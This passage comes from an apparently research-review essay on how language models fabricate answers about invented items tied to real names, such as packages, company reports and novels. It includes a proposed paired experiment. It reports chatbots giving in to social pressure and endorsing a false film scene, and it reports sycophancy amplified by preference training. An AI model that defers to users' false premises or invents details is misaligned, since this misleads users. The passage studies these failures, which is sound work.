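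Invented imports were therefore harder to catch than invented functions. But an invented import can also be a hybrid, such as the made-up module `sklearn.neural` in the real library scikit-learn. A reviewer also knows the code may contain a mistake, but a user who asks for help with `remove_nulls()` gives the model no such warning.

### Real libraries in the wrong language

A transplant is a request to use a real library in a language that does not have it, such as pandas in Rust. This is a mismatched pair, and the model should tell the user that pandas is not available as a Rust crate.

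Dasu and colleagues include transplants in the current benchmark but don't report a fabrication rate for them. The first version reports a rate of 30% for "cross-ecosystem installs", which appear to be the same kind of request. That is lower than every rate in the table's column for that version. A model can detect the mismatch from the library's language, without establishing that something doesn't exist.

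Models did better still with misspelled names of real packages, catching 86% in the current version. But under the first version's scoring, a model could pass by using the correct package without comment. That gives the user working code but no warning about the misspelling, which is a risk if an attacker has registered the misspelled name.

A package name can also turn one kind of probe into another if an unrelated package already has that name. For example, the model MiniMax-M2.7 recommended installing `pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope. PyPI has an unrelated package with that name, so the install command would succeed, and the user would discover the problem only when the code failed to read the files. Testers who move a library's name to another language therefore need to check that language's registry as well.

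### Company reports that may really exist

Companies have no equivalent of a package registry that lists everything they do or publish. In *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, Varga (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o about 100 Hungarian companies, half of them well known and half obscure. All seven questions asked for a web link or document reference.

Two questions concerned what Varga calls fabricated capabilities. One was a request for a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, and the other was a request for published results of a data-protection or cybersecurity audit. A control question was about the company's registration details. A program then checked every source in the replies and labelled it fabricated if the link failed or the publication record didn't exist.

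| Question | Sources tested | Labelled fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory cases or fines | 606 | 56.8% |
| ESG report | 274 | 46.4% |
| Registration details (control) | 290 | 37.6% |
| Audit results | 200 | 26.0% |

Of the two supposedly fabricated capabilities, ESG had a higher rate than the control, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The audit rate was significantly lower than the control.

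More importantly, Varga did not check whether each company had published the report in question. The sample includes OTP Bank and MOL Group, large listed companies that do publish sustainability reports, so for them the ESG question has a true premise and isn't a hybrid probe. The study also measures how often models give sources that fail a check, not how often they accept an invented capability. If a model correctly replied that no audit had been published and gave no link, its answer would not affect the rate.

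Of the 946 sources labelled fabricated, 648 (68.5%) pointed to web domains that responded. Varga interprets this as models adding invented pages to real websites, much as they add invented papers to real researchers' records. But 155 of those sites refused the request or rejected it as malformed, and 15 had server faults, so some of the pages may be real. The other 478 returned "not found", which is better evidence of invention, although a real page that has moved can give the same result.

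Sources for well-known companies failed more often than those for obscure ones (52.7% against 37.9%). Varga argues that familiarity gives a model more material for a plausible but false answer. However, companies with an English Wikipedia article had 63% lower odds of a failed source, after controlling for whether they were in the well-known group. If both results are right, the riskiest companies may be those that a model knows only partly, as with the Saudi data protection law. But judging by the percentages, only 16 of the companies had such an article, and 91% of the sources came from one model, Claude.

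Varga also has a commercial interest in the subject. Varga's website advertises advice on adopting AI and lists Office42 and Neural Awareness as Varga's businesses. The paper carries the Neural Awareness name and argues that each company needs its own audit of how AI systems represent it, which could bring a consultant work. Varga has published the data and code, so others can check the results. A check would be useful because the paper gives two values for the same test of the difference between well-known and obscure companies, 45.3 and 18.4, and only the first matches its counts. A better test of invented capabilities would start with companies known to have published no audit, and would also ask the models the same question about companies that do not exist.

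## Whether a real anchor raises fabrication, and why

Varga's study did not test invented companies for comparison, and most research on hybrid probes has the same gap. No published study appears to have tested the same models on hybrid and wholly invented probes that differ only in whether the entity is real. The available comparisons also change the subject, the wording or the kind of answer, and their results conflict.

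Three other differences between the cases may explain some of the conflict: how much the model has learned about the anchor, whether the anchor's inventory is open or closed, and whether the question is about something's existence or its details.

### Three differences between the cases

Models usually fabricate less about anchors they know well. For example, they fabricated less about the GDPR than about the Saudi law. But a model can know enough about an anchor to discuss it and still know only some of the items that belong to it. Zhong and colleagues found that when GPT-4o named at least one of a paper's authors correctly, it missed the first author 41.7% of the time and the tenth 70.5%. A paper's author list is fixed and complete, but a model that remembers only the first few names can't use the list to rule out a false name further down.

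A closed inventory also has to be small enough to learn. The five largest models that Dasu and colleagues tested, with 80 billion parameters or more, fabricated in response to 15% of requests for invented Java classes or functions, but 87% of requests for invented npm packages. From the smallest models to the largest, the rate fell from 88% to 61% for plausible inventions of all kinds, and from 84% to 32% for theoretical impossibilities, such as an algorithm that would break a proven limit on speed. A capable model can work out that a task is impossible, but it can't work out by reasoning alone that nobody has published an npm package called `dotenv-vault-lite`, which 16 of the 17 models treated as real.

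The form of the question also affects fabrication. Across the six models that Jung and Gonen tested on their whole benchmark, fabrication averaged 16.2% when the models were asked whether an invented thing exists and 33.4% when they were asked what it means. Such a difference could be mistaken for an effect of the anchor, as may have happened with GPT-4's results on court cases and dissents.

These differences may explain some of the conflict, but they don't settle whether a real name itself raises fabrication. There are four main reasons to think it might. More than one could apply to the same reply, but they lead to different predictions.

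### Recognising the name switches off caution

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name suppressed the features that make the model decline to answer. If other models work the same way, a model that normally declines questions about people it doesn't recognize should fabricate more about an invented novel attributed to Percival Everett, a real author, than about one attributed to Oswin Tarrabeck, a made-up one. In a model that never declines, the familiarity of the name should make no difference.

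*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well a panel of models recognises names. The panel often replied "unknown" for groups of names it rarely recognised, and almost never for universally known names. Some models, however, never replied "unknown" and produced a confident biography for everyone. The difference between groups supports the link between recognition and refusal, but it doesn't show that recognition causes fabrication, because a model that recognises a real person should answer a question about who they are.

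The GDPR fits this explanation least well, because models invented fewer articles for it even though it is the better-known law. One could reply that recognition raises fabrication only when a model knows too little about what it recognizes, as with the smallest Bielik model and famous athletes. This version is plausible, but it can fit nearly any result unless researchers measure recognition and knowledge separately for each anchor, as Brzezinka did.

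Another difficulty is that a hybrid probe also contains something unfamiliar, which can trigger a model's signal for unknown names, as the invented Beatles song did for Ferrando and colleagues. The model might therefore fabricate an answer even when this signal is active. Brzezinka calls connecting such signals to behaviour "unfinished engineering", and in one Gemma model steering did control refusal. However, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) shows that a signal can identify invented places, such as a country called Norlandia, even if researchers can't use it to change the reply.

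### Associations supply a plausible answer

A real name also gives a model material for inventing details, such as Everett's usual themes. If this is why anchors raise fabrication, the false details should be traceable to the anchor, and the model should tend to repeat them when asked again.

*What's in a Name?* (2026) looked for traces of real drugs in replies about drugs that do not exist. Drug names often contain a part that marks a class of medicine, such as "-statin" for a group of cholesterol drugs. Models can use these parts to guess what an invented drug does. The researchers examined 70 replies that treated a fictitious drug as real. In 22 of them, every claim was traceable to real drugs. Another 33 mixed traceable and untraceable claims, and 15 contained nothing traceable. Most replies that accepted a fictitious drug expressed no uncertainty.

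Models can follow a familiar association even when the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Similarly, a model asked about *The Rainmakers* may give the usual kind of response to "what happens in the last chapter" despite the doubt that the title ought to raise.

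It is less clear that fame makes the pull stronger. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that between about 40% and 70% of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. That figure needs a baseline before it can show a preference for famous names, because if the right answer is an obscure film director, most of the other directors a model could name will be better known. Hu and colleagues' questions have a baseline because they offer only two candidates, and models made fewer errors on them when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

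Associations are also a problematic explanation for a difference between hybrid and wholly invented probes, because invented names have associations of their own. The fictitious drugs show this, as do the models that placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States. A model can also add a real anchor itself. When asked about the invented package `@secure-io/sanitize`, MiniMax-M3 replied that it came "from Microsoft's secure-io scope". Dasu and colleagues point out that the invented connection to Microsoft removes a reader's reason to check whether the package exists.

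Associations seem to explain what a model makes up better than why it answers at all. The experiment with fictional people and their surnames is an exception, because stronger associations there also made models less likely to decline. A real author's name could have the same effect, but only if it carries stronger associations than the invented name it replaces.

### The model defers to the user

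A model may also go along with a user who seems to believe that *The Rainmakers* exists, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* gives an example with a real film and an invented scene. Most chatbots correctly say that *Good Will Hunting* has no scene that refers to Adolf Hitler, but when the user applies some social pressure, many of them agree that it does and describe the scene. The film and the false claim stay the same, so lack of knowledge can't explain the change.

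One possible source of this habit is preference training, in which developers reward a model for the kinds of reply that people rate highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this would make a model agree with more false beliefs. Let *p* be the probability that the model accepts a false premise before preference training. For a given prompt, the change in that probability is

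$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Here *m*~1~ is the average weight that training gives to replies that accept the premise, and *m*~0~ is the average weight for replies that correct it. Replies with higher rewards get higher weights. If raters prefer agreement, *m*~1~ will tend to be larger than *m*~0~ and acceptance will rise.

Suppose preference training gives replies that accept a false premise twice the weight of replies that correct it. A model that accepted the premise half the time before training will then accept it 67% of the time, while one that accepted it 1% of the time will reach only 2%. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost vanishes when the original model is confident in its knowledge. Preference training should therefore do little damage to answers about a statute the model knows thoroughly, and the most damage where the model is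 unsure. That would fit the suspicion that partly known anchors are the riskiest.

The theory covers what happens if the rewards favour agreement, but not how much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of it was present before that stage. They studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, and scored every copy on three tests of sycophancy. This gave nine comparisons between a model that had only learned from example conversations and the same model after preference training. Sycophancy rose in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every comparison, the earlier copy's score was at least 92% of the later copy's.

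One of the three tests includes statements that rest on a questionable assumption and checks whether the model challenges it. Overall scores on that test were between 41% and 53% after pretraining. Training on example conversations raised them to between 75% and 84%, and preference training then changed them by at most 4 points. Training on example conversations therefore seems to matter more than preference training, at least in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But most of the test concerns personal advice, and the overall score also counts emotional validation and indirectness, so the results are weak evidence about invented novels.

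Other evidence suggests a larger role for later training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it. "Alignment tuning" can cover training on example conversations as well as on preferences, so the two results may not conflict. Shapira and colleagues' theory is also consistent with a rise in only four of nine comparisons, because it predicts an increase only when the rewards favour agreement.

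Deference may depend less on pressure than the film example suggests. In Dasu and colleagues' test, models fabricated 63% of the time when the user presented the task as part of a routine service update, compared with 56% when the user mentioned an instruction from a technical lead and 52% when the user had a deadline. A request that sounded already settled was apparently harder to question than an urgent one. A hybrid probe is somewhat similar, because it presents the invented novel as an established fact in a question about the last chapter.

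The serious objection to explaining the effect of anchors by deference is that deference applies to every false premise. Someone who asks about a novel by the invented author Tarrabeck seems just as convinced that it exists as someone who asks about an invented novel by Everett, a real author. For deference to produce more fabrication on hybrid probes, the real name would have to make the user seem more credible or make the model less sure that the premise is false.

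Evidence from citations suggests that a famous name doesn't lend its authority to an invented work. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on claims with and without citations, some of which were fabricated, and found that the prestige of the cited publication made no difference. Citations also don't always increase agreement. A fabricated citation made every model more likely to deny a true claim, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

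Those citations were evidence for a claim, not the subject of the question, so the result may not carry over to authors. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are different tendencies, and its method could help separate them here. The method keeps the question and the wrong answer the same, but attributes that answer either to "a verified expert source" or to a user who claims to be an expert. A tester could similarly write two versions of a probe, one in which a publisher's catalogue mentions *The Rainmakers* and one in which the user does.

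### The premise may be reasonable

Real authors have many works that a model has never seen or can't recall, so it is often sensible to believe a user who mentions one. Some made-up numbers show how sensible. Suppose users name 1,000 works by real authors, of which 900 are real and 100 are mistakes or inventions, and that the model can recall 30% of the real ones. It fails to recall 630 real works and all 100 invented ones. The probability that an unrecalled work is real is then

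$$\frac{630}{630 + 100} \approx 0.86 .$$

The model would usually be wrong if it told the user that such a work did not exist. With a well-learned statute, the position is reversed. If the model can recall 99% of the real articles, it fails to recall only nine of the 900, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{9}{9 + 100} \approx 0.08 .$$

This explanation predicts that models will accept more inventions when the inventory is large and poorly known, which fits the contrast between npm packages and Java classes. It also predicts that a warning will help, because it raises the prior probability that an item is invented. If half of the 1,000 works are invented and the model still recalls 30% of the real ones, a work it doesn't recall has only a 0.41 probability of being real. The one-line caution that cut GPT-5's errors on invented medical details may have worked partly this way.

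However, a probability of 0.86 or 0.08 doesn't justify inventing the contents. A model that thinks *The Rainmakers* is probably real can be excused for accepting the title, but it should say that it doesn't know the book. At 0.08, it should say that the statute doesn't appear to contain the article. The calculation also doesn't account for GPT-OSS 20B's answers. The model denied that most invented events had happened, then gave a location for most of them when the question changed.

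The arithmetic doesn't clearly favour the hybrid probe either. A model that has never heard of an author can recall none of that author's books. With the same share of real works, an unfamiliar book by an unfamiliar author would have a 0.90 probability of being real, slightly higher than for Everett. A famous anchor gives the model more to check the title against. The premise of a hybrid probe is more reasonable only if people make fewer mistakes about the works of authors that models know, and nobody seems to have measured that.

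### Moses and the ark

People also accept false premises about familiar things. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although many of them know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981, and *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises their experiments.

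Erickson and Mattson warned their participants that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer. Across four faulty questions, people who had the relevant knowledge still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. In a second experiment, they turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether they were true. The error rate fell to 26.5%. The false part is easier to catch when the sentence is about it, which is close to Strawson's view of the King of France and the exhibition.

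A third experiment replaced Moses with other names. The illusion persisted with Abraham and Adam, who also appear in the Old Testament, but disappeared with Nixon. It was stronger for names closer in meaning to Noah. Later studies confirmed that similarity of meaning matters and found that similarity of sound does too, such as having the same number of syllables and the same first vowel. People also miss the error in a question about Louis Armstrong's famous words on the moon.

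*The Moses illusion*, a review of the subject, describes the best-supported explanation as a two-stage check. Readers first compare the question roughly with what they remember, and inspect it carefully only if something seems out of place. Moses, unlike Nixon, passes the rough comparison because he has so much in common with Noah. Both receive commands from God, and both stories involve water.

Reder and Kusbit told some participants to answer literally and others to overlook small errors, and answering literally was harder. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that people notice the mistake and politely ignore it. If people noticed that Moses was wrong and chose to ignore it, answering literally should have been easier, since it involves one step fewer.

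Speckmann and Unkelbach added a multiple-choice test in which "can't say" was always an option. On average, their 98 participants still chose the answer that fitted the uncorrupted question 9.74 times out of 20. In further experiments, paying people for right answers reduced the illusion only slightly. Neither politeness nor laziness seems to explain much of it.

Language models make the same kind of mistake. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família "located in Madrid", though the church is in Barcelona. A version of GPT-3 accepted the false detail in 72% of such questions. That model is obsolete, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that the underlying error is still worth separating from ordinary fabrication. It uses "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer from a model that can answer an equivalent question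 correctly, and "confabulation" for a wrong answer from a model that lacks the knowledge. By that standard, 36% to 80% of errors in Hu and colleagues' test, depending on the model, look like semantic illusions, because the model had learned the deciding facts.

The comparison with hybrid probes has limits. A question about Moses and the ark pairs Moses with the wrong story, but the answer "two" is true of that story, so nobody has to make anything up. The illusion could help to explain why a model accepts *The Rainmakers* as real, but not how the model comes up with a last chapter for it. It does suggest that testers could vary how well the invented part fits the anchor. A model might accept a satirical Western by Percival Everett more readily than a dentistry textbook by him, just as people accept Moses more readily than Nixon.

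### A matched experiment

A direct test of the anchor would start with 100 question templates, such as "What happens in the last chapter of [author]'s novel [title]?" Each template would appear in four versions: an ordinary question, a hybrid probe, a mismatched pair and a wholly invented probe. The hybrid and wholly invented versions should share a title, because otherwise a difference between them could come from one title being more believable. For example, the hybrid version could ask about Percival Everett's *The Rainmakers* and the wholly invented version about Oswin Tarrabeck's *The Rainmakers*.

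*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for building such sets. A model is told to find the main named entity in a real question, replace it with a blank, and fill the blank with a fictional entity of the same type, leaving every other word unchanged. This produces only ordinary questions and their invented counterparts, so a tester would still need to add the hybrid version and the mismatched pair.

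The tester also has to check that the model knows the anchor. Before the main test, the tester could ask the model three factual questions about each real author in separate conversations and keep the authors for whom it gets at least two right. The tester should also check that the model does not know the invented authors, and their names should hint at nothing. The questions should ask for details that nobody could guess. The ordinary questions should include some about obscure real works. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* includes a similar, useful control that uses real places whose names sound invented, such as Vanuatu.

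Each question would go to the model in a new conversation. Ideally, the grader wouldn't know which version a reply belongs to, but the reply will usually repeat the author's name, so the tester should at least replace the names before grading. The grader should record fabrication, abstention, premise rejection and wrongful denial as separate categories.

Suppose the model fabricates on 40 of the 100 hybrid probes and 25 of the wholly invented ones. These numbers are hypothetical, as are those in the table, which shows how the two results might combine.

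| | Fabricates about the invented author | Does not fabricate about the invented author |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabricates about the real author** | 18 | 22 |
| **Does not fabricate about the real author** | 7 | 53 |

The 18 templates on which the model fails both times and the 53 on which it fails neither time give no evidence of a difference. The other 29 do. If the real name had no effect, they should split about evenly, but the model fails only in the hybrid version on 22 of them and only in the wholly invented version on 7. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results like these, measures how uneven the split is:

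$$\chi^2 = \frac{(22 - 7)^2}{22 + 7} = \frac{225}{29} \approx 7.76 .$$

The corresponding *p*-value is about 0.005, so a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 200 experiments if the name made no difference. (An exact calculation gives 0.008.) The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25. So 100 templates would be enough to detect an effect of this size but not to measure it precisely.

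Even a clear result would apply only to one model and one type of question, and it would not show why the name mattered. For that, the tester would have to change one more thing at a time:

| Explanation | Change to the hybrid probe | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition switches off caution | Use a real author whom the model does not recognise | Fabrication falls to about the level for invented authors |
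| Associations supply an answer | Ask for a detail unrelated to anything the author is known for | Fabrication falls, or the details no longer resemble the author's real work |
| The model defers to the user | Have the user say that the novel may not exist | Fabrication falls, probably for invented authors as well |
| The premise is reasonable | Ask about an article of a statute that the model knows thoroughly | Premise rejection rises |

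Some of the predictions overlap. An author the model doesn't recognise also has fewer associations, so a fall in fabrication would support both explanations. The false details could help separate them. If the real name only switches off caution, the fabricated chapter might be as generic as one about Tarrabeck's novel, but if associations matter, it should read like something Everett might have written.

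### Failures that follow recognition

A developer could make a model do very well on wholly invented probes by training it to decline whenever it doesn't recognise a name. This would be worth doing, since people do ask about things that don't exist. But the training might not help with a question about an invented novel by a famous author, because the model would recognise the author's name, and even a perfect score on wholly invented probes wouldn't reveal the problem.

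Cheang and colleagues found a similar gap with real facts, when refusal training had little effect on errors that drew on a familiar person's name. Such errors can also be hard to detect without outside information. Hu and colleagues tried several standard detectors on Llama's answers about pairs of scientists, and those that used no outside information had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.66. A method that compared the answers with full profiles of both scientists reached 0.99. A tester who relies on a model's apparent confidence would miss many of these errors. Hybrid probes avoid this problem because the tester knows in advance that the invented part is false.

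Hybrid probes can therefore detect failures that occur after a model recognises a name. The model may answer less cautiously, or describe a real book under the invented title. It may make up a plot from the author's usual themes, or fail to use the list of the author's novels it learned in training. It may also overcorrect and deny that the author exists. A question about Oswin Tarrabeck can't produce any of these failures, because they all require a real person.
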